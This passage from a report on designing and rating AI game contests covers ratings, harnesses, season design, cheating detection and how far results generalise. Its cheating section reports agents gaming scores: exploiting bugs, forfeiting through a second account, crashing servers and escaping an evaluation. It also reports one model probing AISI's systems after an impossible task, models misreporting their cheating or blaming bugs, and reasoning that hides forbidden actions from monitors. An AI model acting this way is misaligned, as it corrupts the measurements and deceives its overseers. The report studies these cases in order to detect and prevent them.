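Several checks suggest that the top of the table is stable. Plomecka and colleagues tried six other ways of combining the games, such as averaging each model's rank across games. The same four models took the top four places under five of them, and under the sixth GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra swapped fourth and fifth place. The top four stayed the same whichever game was left out.

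The middle of the table is less certain. The data separates 693 of the 741 possible pairs of models, but only 11 of the 38 pairs that are next to each other in the ranking. A reader can be confident that the tenth-placed model is better than the thirtieth, but usually not about which of two adjacent models is better.

### Why a changed harness is a new entry

Eight of the 23 models in the first release moved to an updated harness before the November release. Plomecka and colleagues entered them as new competitors and dropped about 35,500 matches that involved the old versions. Rating the eight models again took almost as many new matches.

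The results justify the expense. The ratings of all eight models that had changed rose, by between 21 points for Grok 4.3 and 101 for Claude Opus 4.6. A 101-point gain would raise an agent's expected score against an equal opponent from 50% to 64%. Among the 15 models that hadn't changed, only two of 105 pairs swapped order and no model moved more than one place. With the other eight included, 34 of 253 pairs swapped and one model moved eight places.

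Bradley–Terry assumes that each entry has one fixed strength. Combining the old and new matches would have given Opus 4.6 a rating somewhere between 46 and 147 that described neither version. The interval around it would also have been misleadingly narrow, because the bootstrap doesn't account for the matches coming from two different agents.

The same rule should apply to anything else that changes how an agent plays, such as its effort setting, its budget or the notes it keeps from earlier seasons. If an operator rewrites an agent's prompts halfway through a season, the agent is in effect a new competitor.

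### When the results go round in a circle

A rating can mispredict matches even when the agents don't change. Suppose A beats B in 15 of 20 matches, B beats C in 15 of 20, and C beats A in 15 of 20. Each has won 20 of its 40 matches, so Bradley–Terry rates them equally and gives each agent a 50% chance in every match. That is wrong for all three pairs, and more matches wouldn't fix it. A trading game could easily produce such a cycle if raiders beat traders, traders outgrow heavily armed agents, and armed agents beat raiders.

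Circles can also appear by chance. In the social deduction game Werewolf, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found about two circles in a typical sample of 1,000 games but none in the full set of 31,472. An organiser who sees a circle after a few seasons should therefore first suspect chance.

Some surprising match-up results persist with much more data. In a poker tournament where each pair played 20,000 hands, GPT-5 mini finished last by a wide margin but won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which finished two places higher. Gemini folded more often than any other model when its opponent opened with a raise, and GPT-5 mini raised with 98% of its hands. These playing styles may explain the result, although nobody tested this directly.

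Two models can also have nearly the same rating for different reasons. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were less than four points apart in Game Arena's first release. Head to head, Opus 5 won 54 to 13 with one draw across four board games, while GPT-5.6 Sol won all eight chess matches and 118 of 200 at poker. The organiser should publish the results for each pair and each game alongside the ratings, so readers can see where the ratings predict badly.

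### Ratings that move with the pool

A model's rating can change when opponents are added, even if the model doesn't. GPT-5.5 was the same model in the same harness in both Game Arena releases, but its rating fell from 310.6 to 283.6, and the intervals for the two ratings don't overlap. Claude Opus 5's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol grew from 3.7 points to 26.4, although neither model had changed. If a single strength described each model perfectly, adding opponents would make the ratings more precise but wouldn't change them systematically.

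This happened because the new opponents brought new match-ups, and each model's single rating had to cover those too. The choice of zero can't explain it, because the gap between two models doesn't depend on the zero, and Plomecka and colleagues keep the average rating of the 15 unchanged models constant. Bootstrap intervals don't account for the effect of new opponents, because every redrawn set of matches has the same opponents.

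Adding a copy of one model can change the other models' ratings. Suppose a second version of C, which plays exactly like the first, joins the circle of A, B and C. B now has two opponents that it usually beats, and A has two that it usually loses to. If every pair plays 20 matches and the two versions of C draw level, the fit puts B 88 points above A, which predicts that B would score 62% against A. B actually scores 25%. A company that enters several similar models can therefore unintentionally raise or lower the ratings of other companies' models.

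*Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that isn't affected by copies, even in games with many players whose interests partly overlap. However, few readers of a public leaderboard would know how to interpret the numbers. Limiting each company to one or two entries per season is a simpler precaution, but it only addresses copies from the same company.

The schedule can also affect ratings. When Plomecka and colleagues simulated removing each model and adding it again, the top three models ended up with ratings 61 to 71 points lower. The simulated scheduler quickly stopped their most one-sided matches, so a larger share of their results came from close matches, which moved their ratings towards the middle.

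An anchor helps, but a single anchor can be misleading. *CHSM8* (2026), a study of chess models that follow instructions about playing style, rated its models in two ways. The first used only matches against Stockfish set to a rating of 2000. A model with a score of S against it gets

R = 2000 + 400 × log₁₀[S / (1 − S)]

The second used all 64,746 games among 20 players. The study's own models rose by about 115 points, while some models that did well against Stockfish fell. Using several anchors with different styles would have made a model's rating less likely to depend on how well it played against one particular opponent.

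### What a long season can borrow

A season-long contest can't play as many games as Game Arena. If one agent is 100 Elo points better than another, it should finish higher in 64% of seasons. With 50 seasons, which is more than most organisers can afford, the margin of error on that percentage is about 14 points, just enough to tell 64% from 50%.

Elo ratings are a poor choice for a few seasons. If agent A finishes above agent B in all four seasons, plain Bradley–Terry can't give A a finite rating, because a larger lead always fits the results better. Statisticians solve this by pulling every rating towards a common starting value, but with few results that value largely determines the rating. In *SocialGym* (2026), a set of games that test social skills, ratings based on 54 to 90 episodes per model stayed noticeably closer to the starting value of 1000 than ratings based on about a thousand.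 With four seasons, the organiser should publish each agent's actual scores and the average differences between agents, with uncertainty intervals.

The bootstrap doesn't work well with so few seasons either, because the organiser would have to redraw whole seasons, and four seasons can be redrawn in only 35 combinations. The simpler calculation from the trading example is better because its wide interval more accurately reflects the uncertainty.

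Swapping places also works well in long-running games. With three agents, the organiser can run the same world three times and rotate the starting positions, so each agent starts once next to the richest asteroid. With 14 agents, a full rotation takes 14 seasons, which is probably too many, but the organiser can still make sure no agent always gets a good start. Zhang and colleagues balanced the seats in this way with only 12 matches per configuration in each game.

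The scheduler is harder to adapt, because the organiser can't rerun one pair of agents in a shared world without the others. The organiser could run a few seasons with everyone and then spend the rest of the money on seasons that include all the close contenders. The same agents as before should fill the other places, since changing the opponents could itself change the ranking. The organiser also has to fix the stopping rule in advance, because adding seasons until the favourite is ahead will often produce a winner even when the agents are equally good.

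A few unchanged agents should play in every season as anchors, so that the organiser can compare a model that enters in March with one that entered in January and can tell whether the world has become richer or more dangerous. The anchors needn't be language models. Zhang and colleagues also entered a player that moved at random, which scored 0.8%, and a conventional search program, which scored 44.6%. The search program scored above 65% in five games but below 20% in four others, so it is a useful reference only if readers can see its results for each game.

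Running shorter seasons is the cheapest way to get more evidence. Eight one-week seasons cost about as much as one eight-week season and give eight observations instead of one, but they can't show whether an agent's plans work over two months. An organiser who wants to test long-term planning could run one or two full-length seasons as case studies and base the ranking on the short ones.

The organiser can also publish a table that shows how much is still unknown. For each of the 14 agents, the table would list the rivals it beat by more than the margin of error, instead of numbering the agents from first to last. After four seasons, many of these lists will be short and some will be empty.

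## Checking for cheating and faults in the game

No rating method can correct a score that an agent got from a bug, or lost because its computer froze. The organiser has to find such cases before publishing a ranking, and long live games produce many of them.

### Why long live games invite trouble

An agent in a week-long season has time to try thousands of unusual commands. Many agents can also write and run code, and NIST, the US standards agency, points out that this gives them many new unintended ways to solve a task. Because the agents share a server, one agent's programs may also be able to access another's files.

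NIST's AI centre, CAISI, searched the logs of its past tests for cheating. Hamin and Edelman report in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* that agents cheated successfully in at least 0.1% to 4.8% of runs, depending on the benchmark and the method. The highest figure came from agents that crashed a server instead of exploiting the specified weakness.

Attempts to cheat are more common. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, all five models tested on hacking tasks sometimes tried to break the rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. If each of 14 agents had an independent 10% chance of trying each season, at least one would try in 77% of seasons. The rate may well be lower in a trading game, since hacking tasks involve looking for weaknesses.

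One successful cheat also distorts the results of a season more than those of a question set. On a 500-question test, it adds 0.2 percentage points to the score. In the space trading game, an agent that starts with 400 credits and gets another 400 from a bug on the first day could finish with twice as much as it otherwise would. It could also affect its rivals' results, because it spends the extra money in the same markets.

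Agents may find ways to win without playing. The makers of RoboRaw, a platform where agents compete at chess, poker and puzzles, say that their test agents topped the leaderboard without playing a match. One agent created a second account, challenged it and had it forfeit. Days after the makers blocked this, another agent independently found the same trick. The makers' report is promotional, but the trick is simple enough to be plausible.

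METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that when OpenAI agents broke out of an evaluation in July, they seemed to do so mainly to learn how it was scored.

### Clever play, bugs and leaving the game

In the trading game, an agent that buys all the ore at a station before its rivals arrive is playing cleverly. If it sells the same ore twice because the server mishandles two simultaneous orders, it is using a bug. If it opens a rival's notes or edits its own balance in the database, it is acting outside the game. Lying to a supplier or fixing prices happens within the game, so it raises a question about the agent's conduct but not about whether the records are valid.

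It is often hard to tell clever play from the use of a bug. When the Gemini agents jumped into the void in Minecraft, they reset a stuck dragon through a side effect of how the game loads its world. Hamin and Edelman define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the task works, in a way that undermines the measurement. By that definition the jump was probably fine, because the agents still had to kill the dragon. Selling the same ore twice would be cheating, because the final balance would no longer measure trading.

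Some acts are cheating only because a rule forbids them. *CATArena* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) gives every agent its rivals' code after each round of a programming contest, while *CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) normally keeps it hidden. In Y Combinator's team contests, GPT agents looked for the games' source code, which could have been cheating or good research, depending on the rules.

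An organiser who decides what counts as cheating after the season already knows which agents will gain from the decision. AI Digest's *Beat the hardest game you can!* (2026) describes a week in which agents from several companies played games of their choice. The organiser banned code and cheats because many agents had used solver programs the week before instead of playing. The ban clarified the aim for the second week but could not make the first week's results comparable.

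Vague rules are also a problem, because an agent that interprets them strictly may lose to one that ignores them. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends telling agents all the rules that evaluators will enforce, and no others. CAISI had itself broken this principle in one prompt, which told agents not to look up additional details about a software vulnerability, although its staff considered downloading the software's source code legitimate.

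Nobody can list every bug in advance, but a general rule can cover most of them. For example, the rule could allow agents to use any command the game offers players, but forbid them to read or change anything outside the game or to keep goods or money the server created by mistake.

### A contest between programs

In LLM Skirmish, from February 2026, it is hard to tell whether the last-placed model played badly or its harness was at fault. Five models write programs that command armies in a two-player real-time strategy game. Each side starts with one military unit, three economic units and a building that produces more units. A player wins by destroying the opponent's building. If both buildings survive for 2,000 frames, a score decides the match.

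A tournament has five rounds. In each round, every model submits a program, which plays once against each of the other four. From the second round on, the models can study their previous matches before revising their programs. Five tournaments make 250 matches, with each model playing in 100.

Each model worked in its own Docker container, a sealed-off software environment, using the coding harness OpenCode. The author chose OpenCode because it was not designed for any of the five models. Separate containers matter because a model that could read a rival's new program could write a direct counter to it. The match records would not reveal such a leak, since the counter would still win with ordinary commands.

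| Model | Wins | Losses | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85 | 15 | 1778 |
| GPT-5.2 | 68 | 32 | 1625 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 39 | 61 | 1427 |
| GLM 4.7 | 32 | 68 | 1372 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 26 | 74 | 1297 |

Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 are clearly ahead of the others. The order at the bottom is less certain, because GLM 4.7 won only six more matches than Gemini 3 Pro and the two split their matches against each other evenly.

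To compare programs from different rounds, the author also simulated 7,750 matches in which all 125 programs played each other. Four of the models wrote better programs in the last round than in the first, with Opus 4.5 improving the most. Gemini's programs got much worse, winning 70% of the time in the first round, more than any other model's, but only 15% in later rounds. Gemini would probably have done far better by submitting its first program five times.

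Those first programs were about a quarter as long as the ones from Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and they used simple, aggressive tactics. In later rounds, Gemini loaded more of the old results into its context than any other model. The author suspects context rot, in which a model's work gets worse as its context fills up, but isn't sure whether Gemini used its tools badly or OpenCode was an unusually poor fit for it.

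The collapse began when the harness started supplying old results, which fits both explanations. Rerunning Gemini in a second harness, or in OpenCode with a short summary instead of the full logs, would help tell them apart. Without such a test, Gemini's last place is weak evidence about how well it can plan a battle.

### Scores and files that agents can't touch

The first check is to take every score from the server's records, as Lin and colleagues did in ASIWorld. They also set conditions on what the records had to show. For some achievements, for example, agents had to gather the resources themselves, so a gift from another character would not have counted.

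The Minecraft run showed that agents' own reports are unreliable, and they are no better for finding out who cheated. AISI found that models did not reliably admit to cheating, and described what they had done as wrong less than half the time.

Scores taken from agents' reports may not add up. Suppose ten agents start the trading game with 400 credits each, and the game pays out 20,000 credits for ore and collects 3,000 for fuel. The agents should then hold 21,000 credits in total. If they report 26,000, at least one agent is wrong or lying. If the server records 26,000, the game probably has a bug that creates money.

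Correct totals don't rule out cheating, however. RoboRaw's forfeits were real results on the server, but an organiser could have spotted them from a long run of very short matches against one opponent.

The next check is to isolate the agents' files from each other, and the game server's files from all of them. A leak can be hard to see in the scores. Yang and colleagues let three models read each other's previous code in the game Core War. GPT-5's share of rounds won rose by 7.8 percentage points to 74.6%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell by 1.8 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 5.5. GPT-5 opened its opponent's code in only 12.8% of rounds, compared with 99.3% for Claude. Each model played only 20 tournaments, so the smaller changes could be chance, but clearly the agent that reads its opponents' code most often doesn't have to gain the most.

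A better sign of a leak is an agent that repeatedly counters a rival's plan before the rival has carried it out. The organiser can also record every attempt to open a file and, before the season starts, try to reach the rivals' files from inside one agent's container.

Models have to stay isolated even when the game is broken. AISI once gave a model a task that was impossible because of a configuration error. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. AISI says the attempt could have succeeded against less secure systems.

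### Keeping logs and reading them

Without logs, a technical fault looks like bad play. In AI Digest's games, Gemini 2.5 Pro could not act for most of a day because its computer had frozen. A table of results would have shown only that the model achieved very little.

The organiser also cannot rely on agents to identify faults. Several agents in the same week blamed bugs for their own input errors. Yang and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave unsupported reasons for its losses in more than 17% of rounds, and in 46% of rounds in one game, BattleSnake. If an agent blames a loss on a bug, the organiser should check the server's records.

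Few organisers can read everything the agents do. The 14 agents in ASIWorld took about 111,000 actions, which would take a person 31 hours to read at one second each. AISI uses an AI monitor to look for cheating but also reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results. CAISI advises starting with AI reviewers that flag too much, then using people's corrections to refine the reviewers' instructions. It also combines the judgements of several models and tells them what the intended solution looks like. A game may have no single intended solution, so its reviewers would need the rules and examples of both legal and illegal play.

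The logs should record actions as well as reasoning. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning in 87% of the cases where it cheated, and that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of a forbidden action in 40%.

### When a result is void

The organiser also needs a written rule for results affected by cheating. CAISI suggests discarding the affected runs if rule-breaking is rare, and automatically counting them as failures if it is common. The choice can change a score considerably. Suppose an agent wins five of ten matches fairly, loses three and cheats in two. Its win rate is 62.5% if the organiser discards the two matches and 50% if they count as losses. Counting such matches as losses is safer in a contest, because agents may cheat mostly when they are losing, and discarding the matches would then remove some of their worst results.

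A shared season is harder to deal with, because removing the cheat's score doesn't undo its effect on everyone else. If an agent used duplicated money to corner the ore market, the organiser should void the season for its rivals and rerun it. The cheat should still be ranked last in the voided season; otherwise, an agent that was losing could escape a bad result by cheating.

The rule should also cover failures that don't involve cheating. LLM Skirmish gives a model up to three attempts to fix a program that fails its checks, whereas Yang and colleagues give the round to the opponent if a program is invalid. Either rule works if it applies to every model. Without a rule, one model may have ten published runs and another seven, and readers can't tell whether the missing three crashed or were left out because the results were bad.

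### Freezing, fixing and rerunning

Lin and colleagues use one fixed version of ASIWorld for each season, although the game keeps growing. Updating a game mid-season may make many agents' scores jump or fall on the same day. On a leaderboard that stays open for months, models that enter after an update that raises scores may rank higher without playing any better.

The organiser should leave minor bugs alone until the season ends, so that every agent faces the same game throughout. But if a bug lets agents create money or read each other's files, the organiser should stop the season, fix the bug and start again.

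All entrants should play again after a major fix, including those that never used the bug, because their rivals may behave differently. RoboRaw's makers say that when they blocked the false wins, the agent's software broke down completely. The agent then rewrote its connection to the platform and started winning fairly, so its score from before the fix didn't predict how it would play afterwards.

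Without reruns, a model that benefited from the bug can stay ranked above a better model that entered after the fix. Reruns also show how much the bug mattered. If one agent's average over several seasons falls from 1,500 credits to 900 in the reruns while the others' averages stay about the same, most of its lead probably came from the bug.

When a full rerun costs too much, old logs may provide a partial answer. According to CAISI, after people found that agents on SWE-bench could look up fixes in a project's version history, outsiders used the benchmark's public logs to assess how much this had affected the leaderboard.

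### What outsiders can check

TinyAIArena, a contest for AI players, launched without explaining its rules or how it calculated its ratings, so nobody outside the project could check whether its ranking was right. Readers of a leaderboard like that can't tell whether a 100-point lead comes from ten matches or a thousand, whether a crash counts as a loss, or whether agents could see each other's files.

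LLM Skirmish is much easier to judge because its author published the round structure, the harness and the results by round. A reader who saw only the final table would conclude that Gemini 3 Pro was the weakest player and have no reason to suspect the harness.

Published logs can also help evaluators find differences in their test setups that they had missed. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. The benchmark's documentation did not clearly state which setting to use, and CAISI discovered the difference by reading the transcripts the others had posted.

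The organiser should publish the rules, scoring formula and game version before the season. It can hold back the logs until the season ends, so that operators can't use them to copy a rival's strategy. It should then publish them with a list of every run it started, including voided runs and why each was voided. If the organiser plans to reuse the same world, full logs could give later entrants a walkthrough. In that case it can follow CAISI's suggestion for private tests and release a representative part of the logs, with a description of how it checked the rest.

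## What a high place shows beyond the game

Suppose agent A finishes clearly ahead over 16 seasons of the space trading game, and the server's records prove accurate. This shows that A, with its harness and budget, is better at this game than these rivals. But most people who read a leaderboard want to know something broader, such as whether A's model would be better at running a warehouse.

Showing that the game measures a general ability takes more evidence. If it does, its results should mostly agree with other tests of that ability and predict how well models do on tasks they haven't tried yet. Model A has also beaten only other AI models, so someone has to compare those models with an outside standard.

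### Agreement with other tests

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, makes this kind of comparison in *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, which uses a card-based board game about exploring a wilderness. An agent plays the first part of the game ten times and can take notes that carry over from one playthrough to the next. Each playthrough has 21 objectives, and the agent's score is the better of its last two playthroughs. The agent has no rivals, but one playthrough takes an experienced person two to four hours.

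Epoch AI plots the models' scores against its Capabilities Index, an overall measure of ability, with a line showing the score that the index predicts. If the index predicts nine objectives and a model completes 12, the model lies above the line and is better at this game than its general ability suggests. The closer the models are to the line, the more closely the game's results agree with the other tests.

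A model can miss the line for reasons other than skill. Epoch AI runs each current model only five times, so luck affects the score. The harness also affects it, especially the limit on how much text an agent can build up before compaction. GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher with the lower of two limits, while Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower with it. Those differences amount to between two and three objectives, almost enough to move a model on or off the line in the example above.

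The comparison is also partly circular, because Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists EBR-bench among the 59 tests in the index. One test has little effect on the score of a model that has taken most of the 59, but it could have a large effect on the score of a new model that has taken only a few. Epoch AI could avoid this by recalculating the index without EBR-bench before making the comparison.

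A correlation between a game's results and an index is also more uncertain when it is based on fewer models. If the correlation is 0.6, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the 95% interval with ten models runs from about −0.05 to 0.89, so there might be no relationship at all. With 40 models, it runs from about 0.35 to 0.77.

Even a precise correlation between game results and another test can mislead if the models span several years. Newer models are better at almost everything, so the two rankings may be similar only because 2026 models place above 2024 ones in both. Such a correlation doesn't help anyone choose between two current models.

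Among current models, game results match Epoch AI's index much less closely. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 tied at 169 on the index in October, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. In Andon Labs' simulated vending business, however, Astra's solo average was about two-thirds higher than Opus 5.5's, a gap too large to attribute to luck. Gemini 4 Argon scored only 166 on the index, but its Game Arena rating is 48 points above Astra's.

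Long games may test abilities that fixed tests miss. But an average over 59 tests also hides differences, so two models can tie overall and still be far apart on any one test, game or not. If long games measure something extra, a model that does unusually well in one should also do well in others. Astra and Opus 5.5 don't fit this pattern, because Opus 5.5 finished ahead of Astra in ASIWorld. However, that was a single season in Anthropic's own harness, and with equal weights Astra would have been slightly ahead.

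### A good game can be a doubtful measure

Epoch AI chose Earthborne Rangers to test whether models learn from practice. Its *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) argues that working out an unfamiliar game resembles learning a new job. Earthborne Rangers is obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorised it, and it needs little spatial reasoning, so poor visual perception can't explain a low score.

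Epoch AI hired an outside auditor, Generality Labs, which found no particular flaws in the game tasks but thought the setup for notes and compaction could stop agents from showing how much they can learn. Epoch AI turned down most of the suggested changes because it wants to know how models cope without much help. This is a reasonable aim, but a low score could then mean that a model is bad at organising its notes rather than bad at learning.

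A high score can be just as ambiguous. When GPT-6 Astra came out, its score jumped because it had found a card that let it skip much of the game, including the need to travel efficiently and manage fatigue, which uses up the player's cards. The best human player had used the same card, so Astra was playing well by any normal standard. Epoch AI banned the card anyway because it wanted to measure general learning, not whether a model could find one trick. It reran Astra and three other leading models without the card. Older models keep their earlier scores, which Epoch AI thinks the ban would not have changed much.

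Conclusions can also go out of date quickly. In July 2026, Epoch AI found almost no improvement with practice, even over 30 playthroughs. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both took 2.1 points of fatigue per round, compared with 0.6 for an expert and 3.5 for random play. Within months, Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* reported that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 improve substantially over ten playthroughs, so the July result was not a lasting limit of language models.

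### Predicting results on new tasks

If researchers compare enough game rankings with results from benchmarks the models have already taken, some will match by chance. A stricter test is to publish a game's ranking first, then give the same models new tasks and see whether the order holds.

The choice of new tasks determines what a successful prediction would show. If a ranking from the trading game predicts which models will negotiate well with suppliers but not which will write a good report, the game probably measures commercial skill. If it predicts both equally well, there is a stronger case that the game measures a general ability. The evaluator should also check whether the game predicts anything that the models' existing test scores did not, since otherwise there is no need to spend weeks running it.

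Epoch AI gave six models 11 new tasks drawn from its own work, including graphic design, data tools and short research reports. Each model had one attempt, with about the same background information as a new employee. Mantell and Stewart report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra roughly tied for first, but no model reliably met Epoch AI's standards. The models did best on well-defined work such as coding, and worst when they had to design an informative experiment or interpret its results.

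*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) also found that none of the six models it tested, including the two that now top the index, did the work as well as an employee would. A high rank can therefore identify the best candidates for a job without showing that any of them is good enough for it. With only six models and a few tasks, the study is weak evidence about whether the ranking carries over to real work.

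### When every opponent is an AI model

A league of beginners and a league of grandmasters can produce identical standings, so a contest between models can't show whether they are all weak or all strong. If every model in the trading game overlooks the most profitable route, the winner will still have a high rating.

CodeClash, in which models write programs that compete at games, shows that the top-ranked model can still be far weaker than a human expert. Yang and colleagues ran 1,680 tournaments with eight models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first with an average win rate of 69.9%, but it did not win a single round against a program written by a human expert.

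A single expert opponent is a very demanding reference point, so Yang and colleagues also built ladders of human-written programs for two games, 58 for RobotRumble and 264 for Core War. A model starts at the bottom and moves up each time it beats the next program, and it can revise its code for up to seven rounds against each one. The table gives the rank of the highest human program each model beat in the best of its five runs, next to its rating against other models.

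| Model | RobotRumble rating | Human rank beaten (of 58) | Core War rating | Human rank beaten (of 264) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1423 | 43 | 1641 | 205 |
| GPT-5 | 1293 | 51 | 1199 | 201 |
| GPT-5 mini | 1092 | 57 | 926 | 260 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1044 | 54 | 1043 | 233 |

GPT-5 mini's ranks of 57 and 260 are probably the worst results, although Yang and colleagues describe them as the best. Their reading would mean that GPT-5 mini beat nearly every human program. But in most rankings, rank 1 is the strongest. Reading the ranks this way puts the models in nearly the same order as their ratings, and it fits the paper's conclusion that a substantial gap to human experts remains. Sonnet 4.5 would then have beaten only the weakest 16 of the 58 RobotRumble programs, and GPT-5 only the weakest 64 of the 264 Core War programs.

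All eight models date from 2025, so these results are weak evidence about the best models of December 2026. Newer models have caught up with people in some games but not in others. GPT-6 Astra rarely beat the strongest human-written StarCraft programs, but in Earthborne Rangers, frontier models now do better on average than the median human and occasionally match the best humans.

A human baseline also depends on who plays. In July, Epoch AI's standard for Earthborne Rangers was one experienced player's account of a near-perfect game. Epoch AI then recruited 15 people through its staff's personal and professional networks, paid them $30 an hour for up to 60 hours, and offered bonuses for high scores. The 13 who finished provide a much better reference, but their average could differ a lot from that of 13 regular players or 13 people chosen at random.

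### Games with a fixed difficulty

A game with its own difficulty settings can provide an anchor without any opponents. Epoch AI's SpireClimb uses Slay the Spire, a one-player game about building a deck of cards and fighting a series of enemies. The hardest setting is the same for a model released next year as for one released today.

Six months before the October results, frontier models could barely beat the game. Chen (2026), in *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?*, reports that they now win over 90% of runs at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest. Mantell and Stewart give the figures for the best models:

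| Game and setting | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Top human players (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slay the Spire, base difficulty | 98% | Not given | Not given |
| Slay the Spire, hardest | 17% | 20% | 85% |
| Slay the Spire 2, hardest | 35% | Not given | 95% |

At base difficulty, the game has little room left to separate the leading models. The hardest setting has plenty of room, but the three-point difference between Astra and Sol probably means nothing. Even with 100 runs each, the margin of error on that difference would be about 11 points.

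The original game is nearly ten years old, so models may have read a great deal about how to play it. Epoch AI checked this by testing them on the sequel, which came out in 2026. Astra won 17% of its runs in the original and 35% in the sequel, but the sequel's hardest setting is easier. Comparing Astra with top human players helps correct for that difference. In the original, top players win about 5.7 runs for every loss and Astra wins about 0.2, so the humans' odds are 28 times better. In the sequel, their odds are 35 times better. Astra is only slightly further behind in the newer game, which suggests that it did not depend heavily on old strategy guides. The evidence is rough because the human rates are estimates and people have also had less time to master the sequel.

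A fixed scale still doesn't measure ability in equal steps. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that a small rise in a benchmark score can reflect a huge gain in capability, and a large rise can reflect a small one. Going from 0% to 17% at the hardest setting may well be harder than going from 50% to 98% at base difficulty, even though the score rises less. The scale can show that a model has improved or that it still trails the best players, but not that one model is twice as capable as another.

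A high win rate at the hardest setting doesn't show general ability either. In *Amber Eye*, 8e9f describes a program that won 90 of 100 games of Slay the Spire at that setting with one of the game's characters. 8e9f trained it from scratch on a desktop computer for about a month, over 13.8 million games. The program is far better at Slay the Spire than GPT-6 Astra, but it can't do anything else. Astra's lower win rate is better evidence of general ability because nobody built Astra for this game. If a company started training its models on Slay the Spire, their scores would rise but would be weaker evidence of what else the models could do.

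Completing a very hard game can also be a reference point. *An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra beat NetHack in September 2026 on its third attempt, after 37,140 game turns. Kenny chose the game because models could often explain its rules but not apply them during play. The win shows that Astra can apply them at least sometimes. Astra also wrote its own harness, which removes some doubt about how much a human engineer contributed. But it could consult the game's source code, and one win in three attempts is weak evidence of how often it would win again.

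### Lack of skill or different aims

An agent that is able to win a game can also lose it because it is trying to do something else. This may have happened in the battle royale that Liang ran for OpenRouter, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept offering alliances and won far fewer games than the aggressive Grok 4.1 Fast. Liang attributes Sonnet's result to an "alignment tax", meaning that training the model to be careful and helpful made it worse at this game.

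The full results are less clear. The table shows the four models, out of 11, that scored highest over the 30 games. The zone is an area that shrinks during the game, and players who stay outside it die.

| Model | Wins | Kills | Average score | Zone deaths | Cost per win |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 13 | 30 | 13.1 | 15 | $0.97 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 38 | 12.2 | 13 | $61.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 | 26 | 9.0 | 7 | $26.53 |
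| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5 | 22 | 7.3 | 8 | $26.78 |

Sonnet came fourth on score, but it won more games than any model except Grok. Its friendliness may still have lost it some games. Its five wins are weak evidence that it was better than average, since a given model among 11 equally good ones would win at least that many about one time in eight. Liang treats Sonnet's eight zone deaths as a sign that it was making friends when it should have been fighting. But Grok died in the zone 15 times, so zone deaths aren't evidence of cooperation in particular.

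The games were not independent either, because each model could edit two files between games, one describing its own character and one with notes on strategy. Grok found within a few games that it could ram opponents with a car, and it kept doing so. If another model had found this first, the results might have been quite different.

OpenRouter sells access to more than 600 models, and Liang's article promotes a planned service that would choose one for each task. The company benefits if readers conclude that general rankings are unreliable and cheap models can win. The figures may still be accurate, and Liang published replays that anyone can check. The explanation for the results warrants more caution than the number of wins.

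Sonnet's play offers some support for both explanations. In one game it told a rival that it was nothing personal and then didn't shoot, which looks like reluctance. But it wrote in its notes on the first two games that it froze in one and hit nothing in the other, which looks more like a lack of skill.

Changing the instructions would help separate Sonnet's aims from its skill. Liang could run Sonnet under the original rules, then again with a prompt explaining that the other players are programs, nobody can be hurt and only winning counts. If Sonnet's win rate rose from 17% to 35%, much of its original loss would have been due to its aims. If the rate didn't change, Sonnet might lack the skill, or it might have kept its old habits despite the prompt. A practice range with fixed targets could help tell which, because shooting at a target involves no decision about whether to harm a rival.

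Other models should play under both prompts too, since a clearer goal may help all of them. Grok could also play a version in which teams win together, to see whether it can cooperate when cooperating helps it win. Each comparison would need more than 30 games. With 100 games under each prompt, the margin of error on a rise from 17% to 35% would be about 12 points. At the original price of about $16 a game, those 200 games would cost around $3,200.

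Which score is relevant depends on what the evaluator wants to know. A company that plans to use Sonnet with ordinary instructions will get its habits along with its skills, so the original score may be the right one. Someone who wants to know what Sonnet could do if a user told it to be ruthless needs the score under the second prompt. GPT-6 Astra's early exits in LiveCraft raise the same issue.

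### Real businesses

The most direct way to test whether skill at a business game carries over to real business is to let models run actual businesses. Andon Labs does this in Make Me a Million-Bench, where models come up with their own business ideas and compete to make the most profit. The customers are real people, so a model can't succeed by learning how a simulation calculates demand.

In the early results, all 15 businesses were losing money. Together they had made 12 sales and lost $2,742, or about $183 per business. Andon Labs displays them in three groups of five, which seem to belong to models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

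| Set | Businesses with a sale | Total sales | Combined loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4 of 5 | 11 | $1,013 |
| OpenAI | 0 of 5 | 0 | $447 |
| Google | 1 of 5 | 1 | $1,282 |

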